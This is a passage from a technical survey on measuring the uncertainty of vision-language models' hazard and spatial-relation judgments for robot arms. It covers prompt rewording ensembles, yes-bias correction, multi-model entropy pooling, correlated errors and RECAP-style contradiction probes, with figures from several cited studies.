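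Automatic checks do not reliably catch such shifts. In a study of robot instructions, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote paraphrases and another approved them. One of the authors then judged whether a robot that carried out the original instruction exactly would also have carried out each of the 240 approved paraphrases, and decided that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. This is one person's judgment and may be strict, but it is a reason to have people read every wording before it goes into a robot. For hazard questions, the reader can check that there is no scene in which two wordings would have different correct answers.

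To reduce the risk of changing the question, each rewording should keep the names of the objects, the word that sets the threshold for danger and the list of permitted answers, and vary only the sentence structure and the other words. The engineer should then test each wording on labelled cases, because averaging in one that is much less accurate than the others makes the ensemble worse.

Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, reworded yes/no questions instead of sampling repeatedly because they argue that changing the sampling settings explores too few of a model's possible answers. Their system splits an answer into small facts, such as whether there is a truck, and asks about each in several wordings. On questions about whether objects were present, answers varied more across wordings when the majority answer was wrong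 than when it was right. The difference was highly statistically significant, but with thousands of questions even a small difference would be, so this doesn't show how well the variation detects individual errors.

Rewording also improved accuracy. On adversarial object questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.6% with direct prompting, 81.7% when the system checked separate facts without rewording them, and 84.9% with rewording. The newer CogVLM2 gained less than a point, and its accuracy on an easier set fell from 88.5% to 87.4%. Weighting each vote by its token probability usually worked a little better than counting votes, which supports averaging probabilities when an interface returns them.

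### "Safe?" against "unsafe?"

"Is this movement safe?" and "Is this movement unsafe?" should get opposite answers, so the program needs to convert both to the probability of "unsafe" before averaging them. Asking both questions also tests for yes-bias, the tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the question.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for "Is this movement unsafe?" and 0.6 for "Is this movement safe?" These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4. The log-odds of "Yes" are 1.39 and 0.41. If a constant yes-bias adds the same amount to both, half their difference, 0.49, is the log-odds of "unsafe" without the bias. That is a probability of 0.62. Half their sum, 0.90, estimates the bias. If the interface returns only text, a cruder test is to count how often the model answers "Yes" to both questions.

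The assumption of a constant bias needs checking, since a model may favour "Yes" more strongly when the picture is unclear. A model may also favour "No", as the answers in Fauzan and Surya's fog tests showed. A model that answered "No" to both hazard questions would be just as inconsistent as one that answered "Yes" to both.

Liu and colleagues measured yes-bias on a benchmark of misleading pictures. With direct prompting, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" 12 percentage points more often than the correct answers warranted, and CogVLM2 17 points more often. Taking the majority vote over reworded questions changed these gaps to 0 and −7 points, leaving CogVLM2 with a smaller bias toward "No." All the rewordings were phrased positively, so an ensemble can reduce yes-bias without negated questions.

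Liu and colleagues found that both models often misread negative questions, such as whether a picture contained no balls, even when they answered the positive version correctly. Newer models may handle negation better, but the paired questions should still use the plain adjectives "safe" and "unsafe" and avoid "Isn't this dangerous?", which people also answer inconsistently. If the model fails the paired test on scenes where the right answer is obvious, the engineer should suspect the wording before concluding that the model is unsure about the hazard.

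### Prompt ensembles in robot policies

The most detailed test of prompt ensembles in robotics used policies that output motions. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four such models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation tasks. A typical instruction is to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. Each task set had 10 tasks with 50 starting positions each, for 500 trials.

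The models Zollo and Zemel tested output each motion as a series of tokens. Confidence was the average probability of the chosen tokens before the robot's first movement, and the outcome was whether the robot completed the task. For the ensemble, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rewordings of each instruction, and Zollo and Zemel averaged the confidence over them. The robot always acted on the original instruction, so the rewordings affected only the reported confidence.

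| Model and task set | ECE, original instruction | ECE, average over 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

OpenVLA's calibration error fell by 23–40%, but the other models' error hardly changed. OpenVLA's improvement also held with two other sets of instructions to GPT-4o-mini. The error generally fell as the number of rewordings rose from 1 to 20.

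Better calibration didn't mean better detection of failures. With the ensemble, OpenVLA's average Brier score fell from 0.150 to 0.145 on the Spatial tasks. The model succeeded in 82.8% of those trials, so a constant confidence of 0.828 would have scored 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142, better than both. The same is true on the Goal tasks, and on the Object tasks the ensemble beat the constant only slightly. Much of the improvement probably came from moving the average confidence toward the success rate, which recalibration on labelled cases can also do.

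All of this measures confidence in completing a task, which differs from confidence in a hazard judgment. A trial would count as a success even if the robot carried a full cup over a laptop before putting it on the right plate. The study supports averaging over wordings, but it doesn't show how much this would help with hazard questions.

Li and colleagues asked whether rewordings can also improve such a policy's actions. They ran the original OpenVLA and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, in the same simulator, and added a third policy for some tests. Their consensus method queries the policy with several wordings and executes the medoid, the proposed motion closest overall to the others. The table shows results for the original OpenVLA on 250 trials of the Spatial tasks.

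| What the robot executed | Success |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Consensus of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| At each step, the paraphrase with the highest model confidence | 57.6% |
| Consensus of four samples of one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Consensus of the original and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Consensus of four samples of the original | 86.4% |

Replacing the original instruction with a single paraphrase lowered the robot's performance by 38 points, and voting across several paraphrases recovered little of that loss. Even when the vote included the original instruction, the robot did 17 points worse than with the original alone. Sampling motions repeatedly from one paraphrase scored about 10 points higher than using its single most likely motion, but still 28 points below the original.

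The explanation also applies to hazard questions. Write the output for wording $k$ as $a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is the right output, $b_k$ is the systematic error that comes with that wording, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with mean zero. For an average over $K$ wordings, let $\bar b$ be the mean of the $b_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ the expected squared size of $\varepsilon_k$. If the noise is independent between wordings, the expected squared error is

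$$\|\bar b\|^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{K^2}$$

Adding samples or wordings reduces the noise in the second term. The first term shrinks only if the errors of different wordings cancel. Repeated samples of one question have the same $b_k$, so that error never cancels. OpenVLA's training used one fixed sentence per task, so every other wording was worse, and the errors pointed in similar directions.

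The two studies are compatible because Zollo and Zemel never let a rewording control the robot. But Li and colleagues' result makes the ensemble's confidence harder to interpret, because the ensemble averages over instructions that might have led to failure. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's first motion under a rewording matched its first motion under the original instruction in all six motion dimensions only 10–43% of the time, although most differences were small.

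General-purpose VLMs learn from many phrasings, so their accuracy should depend less on the exact wording. The two stronger policies that Li and colleagues tested performed clearly worse only on tasks where the instruction alone identified the goal. Training the original OpenVLA on paraphrases also removed nearly all of its loss. But if a VLM underrates spills in every wording, an ensemble of rewordings will give the wrong answer with little spread, and the engineer will be able to detect the error only with labelled cases.

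Li and colleagues also tested disagreement between paraphrases as an early warning of failure, using OpenVLA-OFT on a set of tasks with an added distracting object. Its AUROC was about 0.60 from the first decision to the seventh, which is weak but better than the three alternatives they compared, all near 0.5. Successful trials end early and failed ones run to the time limit, so trial length alone predicted failure almost perfectly. On the standard tasks, paraphrase disagreement had an AUROC of 0.84 when they scored whole trials and 0.48 when they scored only the first five decisions. Tests of a hazard signal on robot video should therefore compare cases at the same point in time.

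Their timing data also qualify Zollo and Zemel's expectation that running the rewordings together adds little delay. On one graphics processor, a single query to OpenVLA-OFT took 101 milliseconds, a batch of four took 301 and a batch of eight took 583. The wordings shared the image processing, but the language part of the network had to run for each one.

### Changing the image as well

An ensemble can vary the image as well as the question. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, blur the image by increasing amounts and have a language model reword the question with increasing freedom. They pair each level of blur with the matching level of rewording, collect one answer per pair, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy across the groups. They treat high entropy as a sign that the answer is probably a hallucination. On ten models and four benchmarks, the method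 detected hallucinations more accurately than the alternatives they compared it with.

They stress that the changes must preserve meaning, since a change that alters the right answer will produce disagreement even in a model that makes no mistakes. They argue that blur preserves meaning because it keeps every object and its position. That is reasonable for the school and college questions in their tests, but a hazard can depend on finer detail, such as the water level in a glass, a thin cable or the text on a warning sign. A blur strong enough to remove that detail changes the question.

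Blur can also produce false agreement. If a model answers "No", meaning the movement is not unsafe, whenever it cannot make out the scene, its answers for the heavily blurred copies will all be the same and the entropy will be low. The program should therefore keep the answer for the original picture separate and check whether answers change as the blur increases. It should also use only levels of blur at which a person can still judge the scene.

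More disagreement doesn't necessarily predict failure better. When Li and colleagues shifted the crop of the camera image and slightly adjusted its colours, the policy's motions varied about four times as much as they did across paraphrases, but this larger variation did not predict failure for the first seven decisions of a trial.

### Tests on spatial relations

The tests of rewording closest to the robot's problem involve spatial-relation judgments. In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Imran and Lee (2026) asked about relations such as left, above and near in everyday photographs, and tested a confidence score that combined agreement across five prompts with stated confidence. For BLIP-2, an early open VLM, the score had an AUROC of 0.503 on 312 test cases, enough cases to rule out a value much above 0.57. At the chosen cut-off, the score accepted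 every correct answer but also nearly all the wrong ones.

This is a poor result for agreement, but BLIP-2 was right only 54% of the time, so the test has the same weakness as the LLaVA comparison on robot images. The result was the same for CLIP, but CLIP only scores how well a caption fits a picture and writes no answers, so its result is weak evidence about VLMs. A current model could give a different result. The finding fits the argument about shared errors, since a model that confuses left with right in one wording may well do so in the other four.

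Spatial questions allow a stricter kind of rewording, in which one answer logically determines the other. If the cup is to the left of the laptop, the laptop is to the right of the cup from the same viewpoint. A model that asserts the first and denies the second must be wrong at least once, which can be detected without labels. *Seeking in Space* (2026) put linked questions of this kind to 17 models that explored a space to find the answers. One type of pair swapped the viewer's standpoint with the object the viewer faces, so the correct answers were mirror images. Proprietary models contradicted themselves on 10–37% of these pairs, and small open models did so at close to the 75% rate expected from guessing. By contrast, when the proprietary and larger open models compared two distances, their answers almost always matched their own distance estimates.

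Two correct answers cannot conflict, so each contradiction included at least one wrong answer. When the models followed an ideal route through the scene instead of choosing where to look, the overall contradiction rate for three of the strongest fell below 2.5%. Much of the inconsistency may have come from missing views. For the robot arm, a contradiction is a good reason to move the camera and ask again. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model can mistake the cup for a vase and still describe its position correctly from both sides.

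Disagreement can also come from a faulty question. In the benchmark *VLM-UQBench* (2026), an audit checked 150 questions about spatial relations in computer-generated scenes against the record of each scene. It removed 94 of them, 70 because the description fitted more than one object and 24 because the question had more than one correct answer. If there are two cups on the table, a model that has located both correctly can still give five "Yes" and five "No" answers to "Is the cup left of the laptop?" The program should give each object a unique description or mark it in the image before counting votes.

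## Comparing answers from several models

Repeating or rewording a question cannot expose a mistake that a model makes every time. A second model has different weights and often different training data, so it may answer correctly where the first is consistently wrong. Multi-model disagreement can therefore reveal such mistakes, but measuring it requires running every model on every question.

### Pooling the answers

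The engineer first chooses models from different families. A family is a group of models that share an architecture and much of their training, such as the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Each model receives the same picture and closed question. The program collects ten answers from each model at temperature 1, or reads the normalised option probabilities if the interface returns them.

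Suppose three models each judge the cup's path over the laptop ten times and answer "unsafe" 9, 8 and 2 times. The program can calculate three numbers from these counts.

- The vote share gives each model one vote for its most common answer. Two of the three votes are for "unsafe", so the share is 0.67.
- The pooled entropy is the entropy of the average distribution. The average share of "unsafe" is 0.63, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits. (Using base-2 logarithms, an even split between two options is 1 bit.)
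- The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the models' separate distributions lie from the average one. Here it is 0.31 bits.

The vote share is the crudest of the three, since with three models and two options it can only be 0.67 or 1. Counts of 6, 6 and 4 would also give 0.67, but the divergence would be only 0.03 because all three models would be nearly undecided.

### Splitting the pooled entropy

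Let $p_k(j)$ be the share of model $k$'s answers that choose option $j$, and let $\bar p(j)$ be the average of these shares over the $K$ models. The divergence is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_j p_k(j)\,\log_2\frac{p_k(j)}{\bar p(j)}$$

Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, use a standard identity that links this to the pooled entropy. The logarithm of the ratio is $\log_2 p_k(j) - \log_2 \bar p(j)$, so the sum splits in two. The part with $\log_2 p_k(j)$ is minus the mean entropy of the single models. In the other part, $\log_2 \bar p(j)$ is the same for every model, so averaging over the models only turns $p_k(j)$ into $\bar p(j)$. That leaves $-\sum_j \bar p(j)\log_2 \bar p(j)$, which is the pooled entropy. Rearranging gives

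$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) + D$$

In the example with three models, 0.95 = 0.64 + 0.31. Two models show more clearly why the split is useful.

| "Unsafe" answers from model A | "Unsafe" answers from model B | Mean entropy | Divergence | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled entropy is 1 bit in the first two rows, but the robot should respond to them differently. When both models are undecided, a better view of the cup might resolve the uncertainty. When the models confidently give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong, even though sampling either model alone would have given a confidence near 1. Another photograph may not change either answer, so the robot should ask a person. All the numbers in the last row are 0, and they would still be 0 if both models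 had answered "safe" ten times and were wrong.

The divergence is noisy with ten samples per model. If two models have the same 0.5 chance of answering "unsafe", their counts of that answer will still differ by four or more about 12% of the time, which gives a divergence of at least 0.12. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this noise.

Models can also diverge widely because they apply different standards. One may call any liquid near electronics unsafe and another only if a spill is likely, just as two wordings of a question can set different thresholds for "Yes". If one model answers "unsafe" far more often than the others on labelled cases, recalibrating each model separately before pooling removes some of this consistent disagreement.

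### What CUSP measured

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 200 from the harder MMMU-Pro. Neither test set concerns hazards or robots. They used three classes of model: eight small open models, six large open ones and six commercial ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model gave one main answer and ten samples at temperature 1, except for two commercial models that don't let users set the temperature. For error detection, they formed every group of three models within each class.

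| Model class | Groups of three | AUROC of pooled entropy | Accuracy of the average single model | Accuracy of the pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about 1–4 billion parameters) | 56 | 0.764 | 66.3% | 79.3% |
| Large (about 27–35 billion) | 20 | 0.906 | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Commercial | 20 | 0.793 | 71.0% | 79.7% |

The AUROC figures use entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the accuracy figures are averaged over groups of every size from two models up. The divergence did best among commercial models, with an AUROC of 0.819. The pooled entropy is the sum of the divergence and the models' own entropies, so this suggests that the commercial models' own entropies added more noise than information.

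The commercial result also needs caution because commercial models averaged 71.0%, oddly below the 88.4% average for open models of around 30 billion parameters. Unreadable or missing replies could explain this gap, and they would also affect the divergence. The 20 groups overlap heavily because they come from only six models, and Yu and colleagues warn against treating them as representative of commercial VLMs.

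The accuracy gains would also be smaller for an engineer choosing a model for a robot. They are measured against the average single model, but an engineer with labelled cases would use the best one.

Increasing the number of small models from two to eight raised the AUROC of the pooled entropy from 0.757 to 0.840 but lowered that of the divergence from 0.709 to 0.588. Yu and colleagues explain that the divergence detects conflict between models rather than error. Their highest figure, 0.982, measures how well the divergence identifies questions on which the models' top answers differ, not how often it catches mistakes.

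They also tried giving more weight to models with lower entropy. This helped slightly with large and commercial models, but with eight small models it cut the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.744. A model that always repeats the same wrong answer has zero entropy, so the weighting gives it the most influence. Equal weights are the safer default for a hazard question unless labelled cases show which models should get more weight.

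Sampling took a median total of 2.0 seconds per question for two small models and 8.3 seconds for eight, with the models' times added together. Combining the answers took a few millionths of a second. Free-text answers would take longer to combine because a language model has to group them by meaning first, as in semantic entropy.

In another experiment, three small VLMs described pictures to a text-only model, which then chose the answers to 100 ScienceQA questions. Some robot planners have a similar structure. The pooled entropy of the descriptions predicted the text-only model's errors with an AUROC of 0.619 at best. With 37 errors, the 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.73, so the predictions may have been little better than chance. Uncertainty about what the picture shows cannot reveal a mistake in how the text-only model uses the descriptions.

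### Models that make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same cases, which is the main objection to trusting their agreement. The classical argument for voting, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that voters' errors are independent. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, and a unanimous answer is no more reliable than one model's answer.

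VLMs lie between these extremes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured the errors of 17 VLMs from 8 families on three sets of questions about everyday images. On the largest set, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. For the robot, suppose two models each miss 10% of hazards. If $r$ is the correlation between their misses and $m$ the miss rate, the chance that both miss the same hazard is

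$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If two models each miss 10% of hazards, both miss the same hazard 1% of the time when their misses are independent, 5.8% when the correlation $r$ between their misses is 0.53, and 7.0% when $r$ is 0.67. Choosing a second model from another family helps, but at these correlations it still misses more than half of the hazards that the first one misses. The correlation for hazard questions could well be different, and part of the measured correlation comes from questions that are hard or ambiguous for any model.

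Bugaud also calculated an effective number of independent voters, which would be 17 if the models' errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. The result was between 2.5 and 3.6. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best single model was right but the other models outvoted it. A simple majority vote of all 17 models scored 86.25% on the largest set, against 86.29% for the best model alone. But on questions about text in images, voting raised accuracy from 82.9% to 85.7%.

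A smaller, more varied group does nearly as well as all 17 models. Accuracy-weighted voting among eight models, the best from each family, scored 86.63%, compared with 86.70% for the full group. But variety can lower accuracy when it brings in weak models. Two of the 17 scored below 50% on the text questions, and a method that gave every family similar weight did worse on those questions than ordinary weighted voting. An engineer should therefore test each candidate on labelled hazards first, then choose from different families among those that pass.

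*Hidden Clones* and *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) both find that models with the same architecture fail together more often than models with different architectures. *Hidden Clones* still finds substantial correlation across families, while the other paper describes the correlations between different architectures on college-level image questions as low. How much adding a different architecture helps seems to depend on the questions and the models in the pool.

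Some shared errors come with very high confidence. Zhang used a blurring test to measure whether models use the relevant part of an image, and found that different models tend to ignore the image on the same questions. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families. On six questions he shows, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 all gave wrong answers with token probabilities above 0.99, and blurring the relevant region barely changed those probabilities. The errors included saying that a visible object was absent. Pooled entropy and divergence would be close to zero on these questions, so no threshold on either could flag them.

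Models may be especially likely to share errors about spatial relations. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports, from a qualitative analysis, that the same errors of position, perspective and occlusion often appear in both large proprietary models and small open ones. If three models agree that a cup is behind a laptop, and so clear of it, they may all have misread the perspective in the same way.

### Evidence from text models

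Larger studies of text-only models suggest that better models won't remove the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An engineer who picks the most accurate model from each company may therefore get answers that are less independent than expected.

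Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on hard science questions. Each pair chose the same wrong option on 50–71% of the questions that both models missed, compared with 27–38% expected by chance, though these figures rest on only 12 to 15 questions per pair. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

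These figures don't carry over directly to yes/no hazard questions, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for these questions is how often the models are wrong on the same scene.

Disagreement between models can still reveal errors that a single model repeats in every sample. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. When a model's own samples agreed, other models disagreed with it more often if its answer was wrong. Combining this disagreement with the model's own uncertainty ranked answers better than using that uncertainty alone. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) had a second model evaluate the first one's answer, and used the result to decide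 which exam questions to send to a stronger model. This method scored 0.80 on a measure of how much of the accuracy gap between the first model and the stronger one it recovered, compared with 0.55 for the first model's own entropy.

A robot can therefore treat disagreement as a good reason to stop and agreement as a much weaker reason to proceed.

### Ensembles on physical safety

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of three different models to label 13,692 household plans as safe or unsafe. One example of a plan is turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove. Each model received a picture, the instruction and the full plan. Three experts relabelled a random 1% of the plans without seeing the models' answers. Against the experts' consensus, the vote had an F1 score of 95.65%, while the single models scored between 89.89% and 91.67%. No single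 model gave most of the dissenting answers.

This is encouraging, but the models had an advantage that a robot would not have. Their input included a safety precaution, written when the task was created, to reduce overlooked risks. Without such a hint, on a separate test set, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right about 80% of the time. The 1% sample also contains only about 137 plans. The study measured whether voting makes labels more accurate, not how often a unanimous "safe" was wrong.

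Farooq and colleagues tested three models on navigation but did not pool their answers. No configuration recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames. Even if each model had caught a different 15, together they would have caught only 45, or about 3%. All three would have been wrong on the other 97% or so, and no method of voting could have corrected those answers. Some of these misses may only reflect the distance thresholds used to label the frames.

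The best way to test a robot's own ensemble is to count the labelled hazards that all its models miss. Suppose two models each miss 15 of 100 hazards, and 9 of those are the same. A filter that treats a scene as unsafe when either model labels it unsafe would miss those 9 (9%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%). If the models' errors were independent, the filter would be expected to miss about 2. The filter also raises a false alarm whenever either model does, so the engineer should count false alarms on safe scenes too.

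## Checking spatial answers against evidence in the image

Checking a spatial answer against the image can reveal a mistake even when every sample and every model makes it. If the answer is that a cup is above a laptop, the model shouldn't also answer that the cup is below it, and the cup's position in the image should match. Mirroring the image should swap left and right in the model's answers. An engineer can run these checks without relying on the model's confidence in its first answer.

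Spatial answers need their own check because a VLM can recognise both objects and still be confidently wrong about the relation between them. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, measured how much a statement's probability fell when they replaced the photograph with a black image. With the open model LLaVA-1.5, the size of the drop separated statements about objects in the picture from statements about absent ones with an AUROC of 0.838. On 996 statements about left and right, half of them false, it separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.574. Both objects were visible in the photograph, so replacing it with a black image made "the ball is left of the person" and "the ball is right of the person" less probable by similar amounts.

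### Two benchmarks of spatial relations

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of photographs. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) introduced the VSR benchmark, which has 10,972 pairs of an everyday photograph and a caption such as "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench". The captions cover 66 spatial relations, and each is labelled true or false. On a sample of 500, two new annotators matched the labels 95.4% of the time on average.

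*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduced What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 staged photographs of household objects, in sets of four that differ only in the spatial relation shown. One set might show a mug on, under, left of and right of the same table, so a model can't score well by assuming that mugs usually stand on tables. Half of the photographs show two objects on a black tabletop, which is close to what a robot arm sees. In 2023, the best of 18 models picked the right relation out of four 47.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025, reaches 93.5%.

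### Confident answers to false claims

In *RECAP*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested plain confidence on 1,249 VSR statements with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered "Yes" or "No", and its confidence was the size of the log-odds between the two. With the 20% least confident answers dropped, Qwen3-VL-8B had affirmed 16.8% of the remaining false statements, LLaVA-1.5-7B 72.5% and InternVL3.5-8B 94.6%.

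Dropping the doubtful answers raised the share of false claims that the two weaker models affirmed. Over all answers, LLaVA affirmed 67.2% of false claims and InternVL affirmed 86.3%. InternVL answered "Yes" to 1,155 of the 1,249 statements, and dropping its doubtful answers removed a disproportionate share of its few correct denials. A robot that acted only on InternVL's confident answers would be relying almost entirely on the model's tendency to say "Yes".

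### The contradiction probe

RECAP leaves the model's answer unchanged and decides whether to accept it by asking the same model about a relation that contradicts it. It pairs "left" with "right", "above" with "below", "in front" with "behind", "inside" with "contains", and "on" with "below".

Suppose the model has answered "Yes" to "Is the cup above the laptop?" The program reads the log-odds of "Yes" for that claim, then for "Is the cup below the laptop?", and subtracts:

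$$E = m(\text{claim}) - m(\text{contradiction})$$

If the log-odds for "above" is +1.2, the probability of "Yes" is 0.77, which looks like moderate confidence. But if the log-odds for "below" is +1.5, its probability is 0.82. The evidence is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the image supports "below" slightly better than "above", and the program marks the answer as suspect.

The subtraction cancels a constant bias toward answering yes, as the paired "safe" and "unsafe" questions do. This is probably much of why the method helps InternVL and LLaVA most.

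A "No" needs different treatment, because a cup that isn't above the laptop may be beside it instead of below it. RECAP accepts either weak support for the claim or strong support for the contradiction as a reason for "No", and uses whichever is larger:

$$E_{\text{No}} = \max\{-m(\text{claim}),\; m(\text{contradiction})\}$$

For a cup beside the laptop, the log-odds might be −2.0 for "above" and −1.5 for "below". The evidence for "No" is then 2.0, although the model answers "No" for both relations. For claims about "on", RECAP adds a small penalty if the model answers "No" to whether the object is above its support.

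The last step decides whether to keep using plain confidence. On labelled cases, the program estimates how often the model affirms false claims and how well its confidence ranks those mistakes, measured by AUROC, with a margin for sampling error. RECAP keeps confidence as a veto only if the rate of affirming false claims is clearly below 50% and the AUROC is clearly above 0.5. Otherwise it uses the relation evidence alone.

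When the veto applies, the program converts both scores to percentiles of risk among the labelled cases and takes the higher one. An answer in the 30th percentile by confidence and the 95th by relation evidence therefore gets 95, and the program rejects it if set to keep 80% of answers.

### How much the probe helps

Liu, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test on 20 random splits of the data, using about a fifth of the cases each time to set the thresholds. The table shows averages over the other cases, with 80% of answers kept. The AUROC measures how well each score identifies answers that affirm false claims.

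| Benchmark and model | False claims affirmed, confidence | False claims affirmed, RECAP | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR, Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.8% | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| VSR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.5% | 54.6% | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| VSR, InternVL3.5-8B | 94.6% | 80.2% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| What'sUp, Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| What'sUp, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.8% | 58.0% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
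| What'sUp, InternVL3.5-8B | 82.8% | 70.4% | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Confidence kept its veto in 39 of Qwen's 40 splits and in none for the other two models.

InternVL has an excellent AUROC of 0.94 on What'sUp but still affirms 70.4% of false claims, because the rule is to keep 80% of answers. About 59% of its answers were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would leave errors in about 49% of the answers kept. RECAP came very close to that limit. A robot using this model would need a much stricter cut-off, which would make the good ranking much more useful.

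The case for RECAP is weaker with Qwen, the best of the three models. On VSR, accuracy on the kept answers was 85.3% with RECAP and 85.6% with confidence alone. Liu, Qiu and colleagues also fitted a simple logistic model to the confidence and the answer ("Yes" or "No"), using the same labelled cases. It accepted 12.5% of false claims on VSR and 6.3% on What'sUp, lower rates than RECAP's on both.

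The What'sUp figure depends on the mix of questions, however. Three in four What'sUp statements are false, and about 46% of Qwen's "Yes" answers were wrong, compared with 2% of its "No" answers. A rule that simply assigns low confidence to every "Yes" does well on that mix but could do badly on the mix of questions a robot encounters.

The same data are a stronger reason to compare relations. Qwen's separate yes/no answers on What'sUp were right about 78% of the time, but when Liu, Qiu and colleagues ranked the four relations for each picture by their log-odds, the top-ranked relation was right 93.5% of the time. The model often gives the true relation the highest score and still says "Yes" to a false one. An engineer who needs to know where the cup is should have the model compare the possible relations instead of asking about one.

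On What'sUp, asking about the opposite relation also identified Qwen's false affirmations better than rewording the question did. Relation evidence without the veto had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a score based on five wordings. On VSR, both had an AUROC of 0.69.

The method requires about two and a half times as many likelihood calculations as plain confidence. It also needs token probabilities, but a cruder version works from text alone and rejects the answer if the model responds "Yes" to both questions.

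### Depth and other shared errors

The probe works poorly for "in front of" and "behind". On the depth questions in What'sUp, Qwen affirmed 16.5% of false claims when answers were selected by confidence and 27.3% when they were selected by relation evidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.62. LLaVA and InternVL improved, but their rates of affirming false claims started so high (87.7% and 99.3%) that the results remained unusable.

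Other work suggests why. On a tabletop or a floor, farther objects usually appear higher in the picture, and *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) investigates whether models treat "above" as "far". *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eleven VLMs on scenes where an object's size and height in the picture pointed to the wrong depth order. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the answers followed the misleading cues. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) found three models that did worse than chance on depth when given the real image, so they tended to reverse the answer.

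A contradiction probe can't catch a consistent reversal, because its two questions can share a mistake just as repeated samples do. Suppose the cup is behind the laptop, and the model gives "in front of" a log-odds of +2 and "behind" −2. The difference is +4, which strongly supports the wrong answer. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tried using a different model to supply the relation evidence, but each model's own evidence generally worked better. With Qwen as the checker, the AUROC on What'sUp was 0.85 for InternVL's answers and 0.79 for LLaVA's.

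### Comparing the answer with detected positions

Imran and Lee check the VLM's spatial answers with a separate object detector, GroundingDINO, rather than relying on the VLM to check itself. Their method, which the RECAP paper calls SpatialTrust, uses the detector to draw a box around each named object and compares the centres of the boxes. If the centres are farther apart horizontally than vertically, the relation is "left" or "right", and otherwise it is "above" or "below".

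The program calculates four numbers:

- how well the VLM's answer fits the positions of the boxes, from 0.2 for a contradiction to 1 for a match with a wide gap;
- how little the boxes overlap;
- how confident the detector is;
- the VLM's token probability.

A classifier made of many small decision trees combines these into a probability that the answer is right. Imran and Lee developed it on 705 labelled VSR cases and tested it on the same 312 cases they used to test their score based on reworded prompts and stated confidence.

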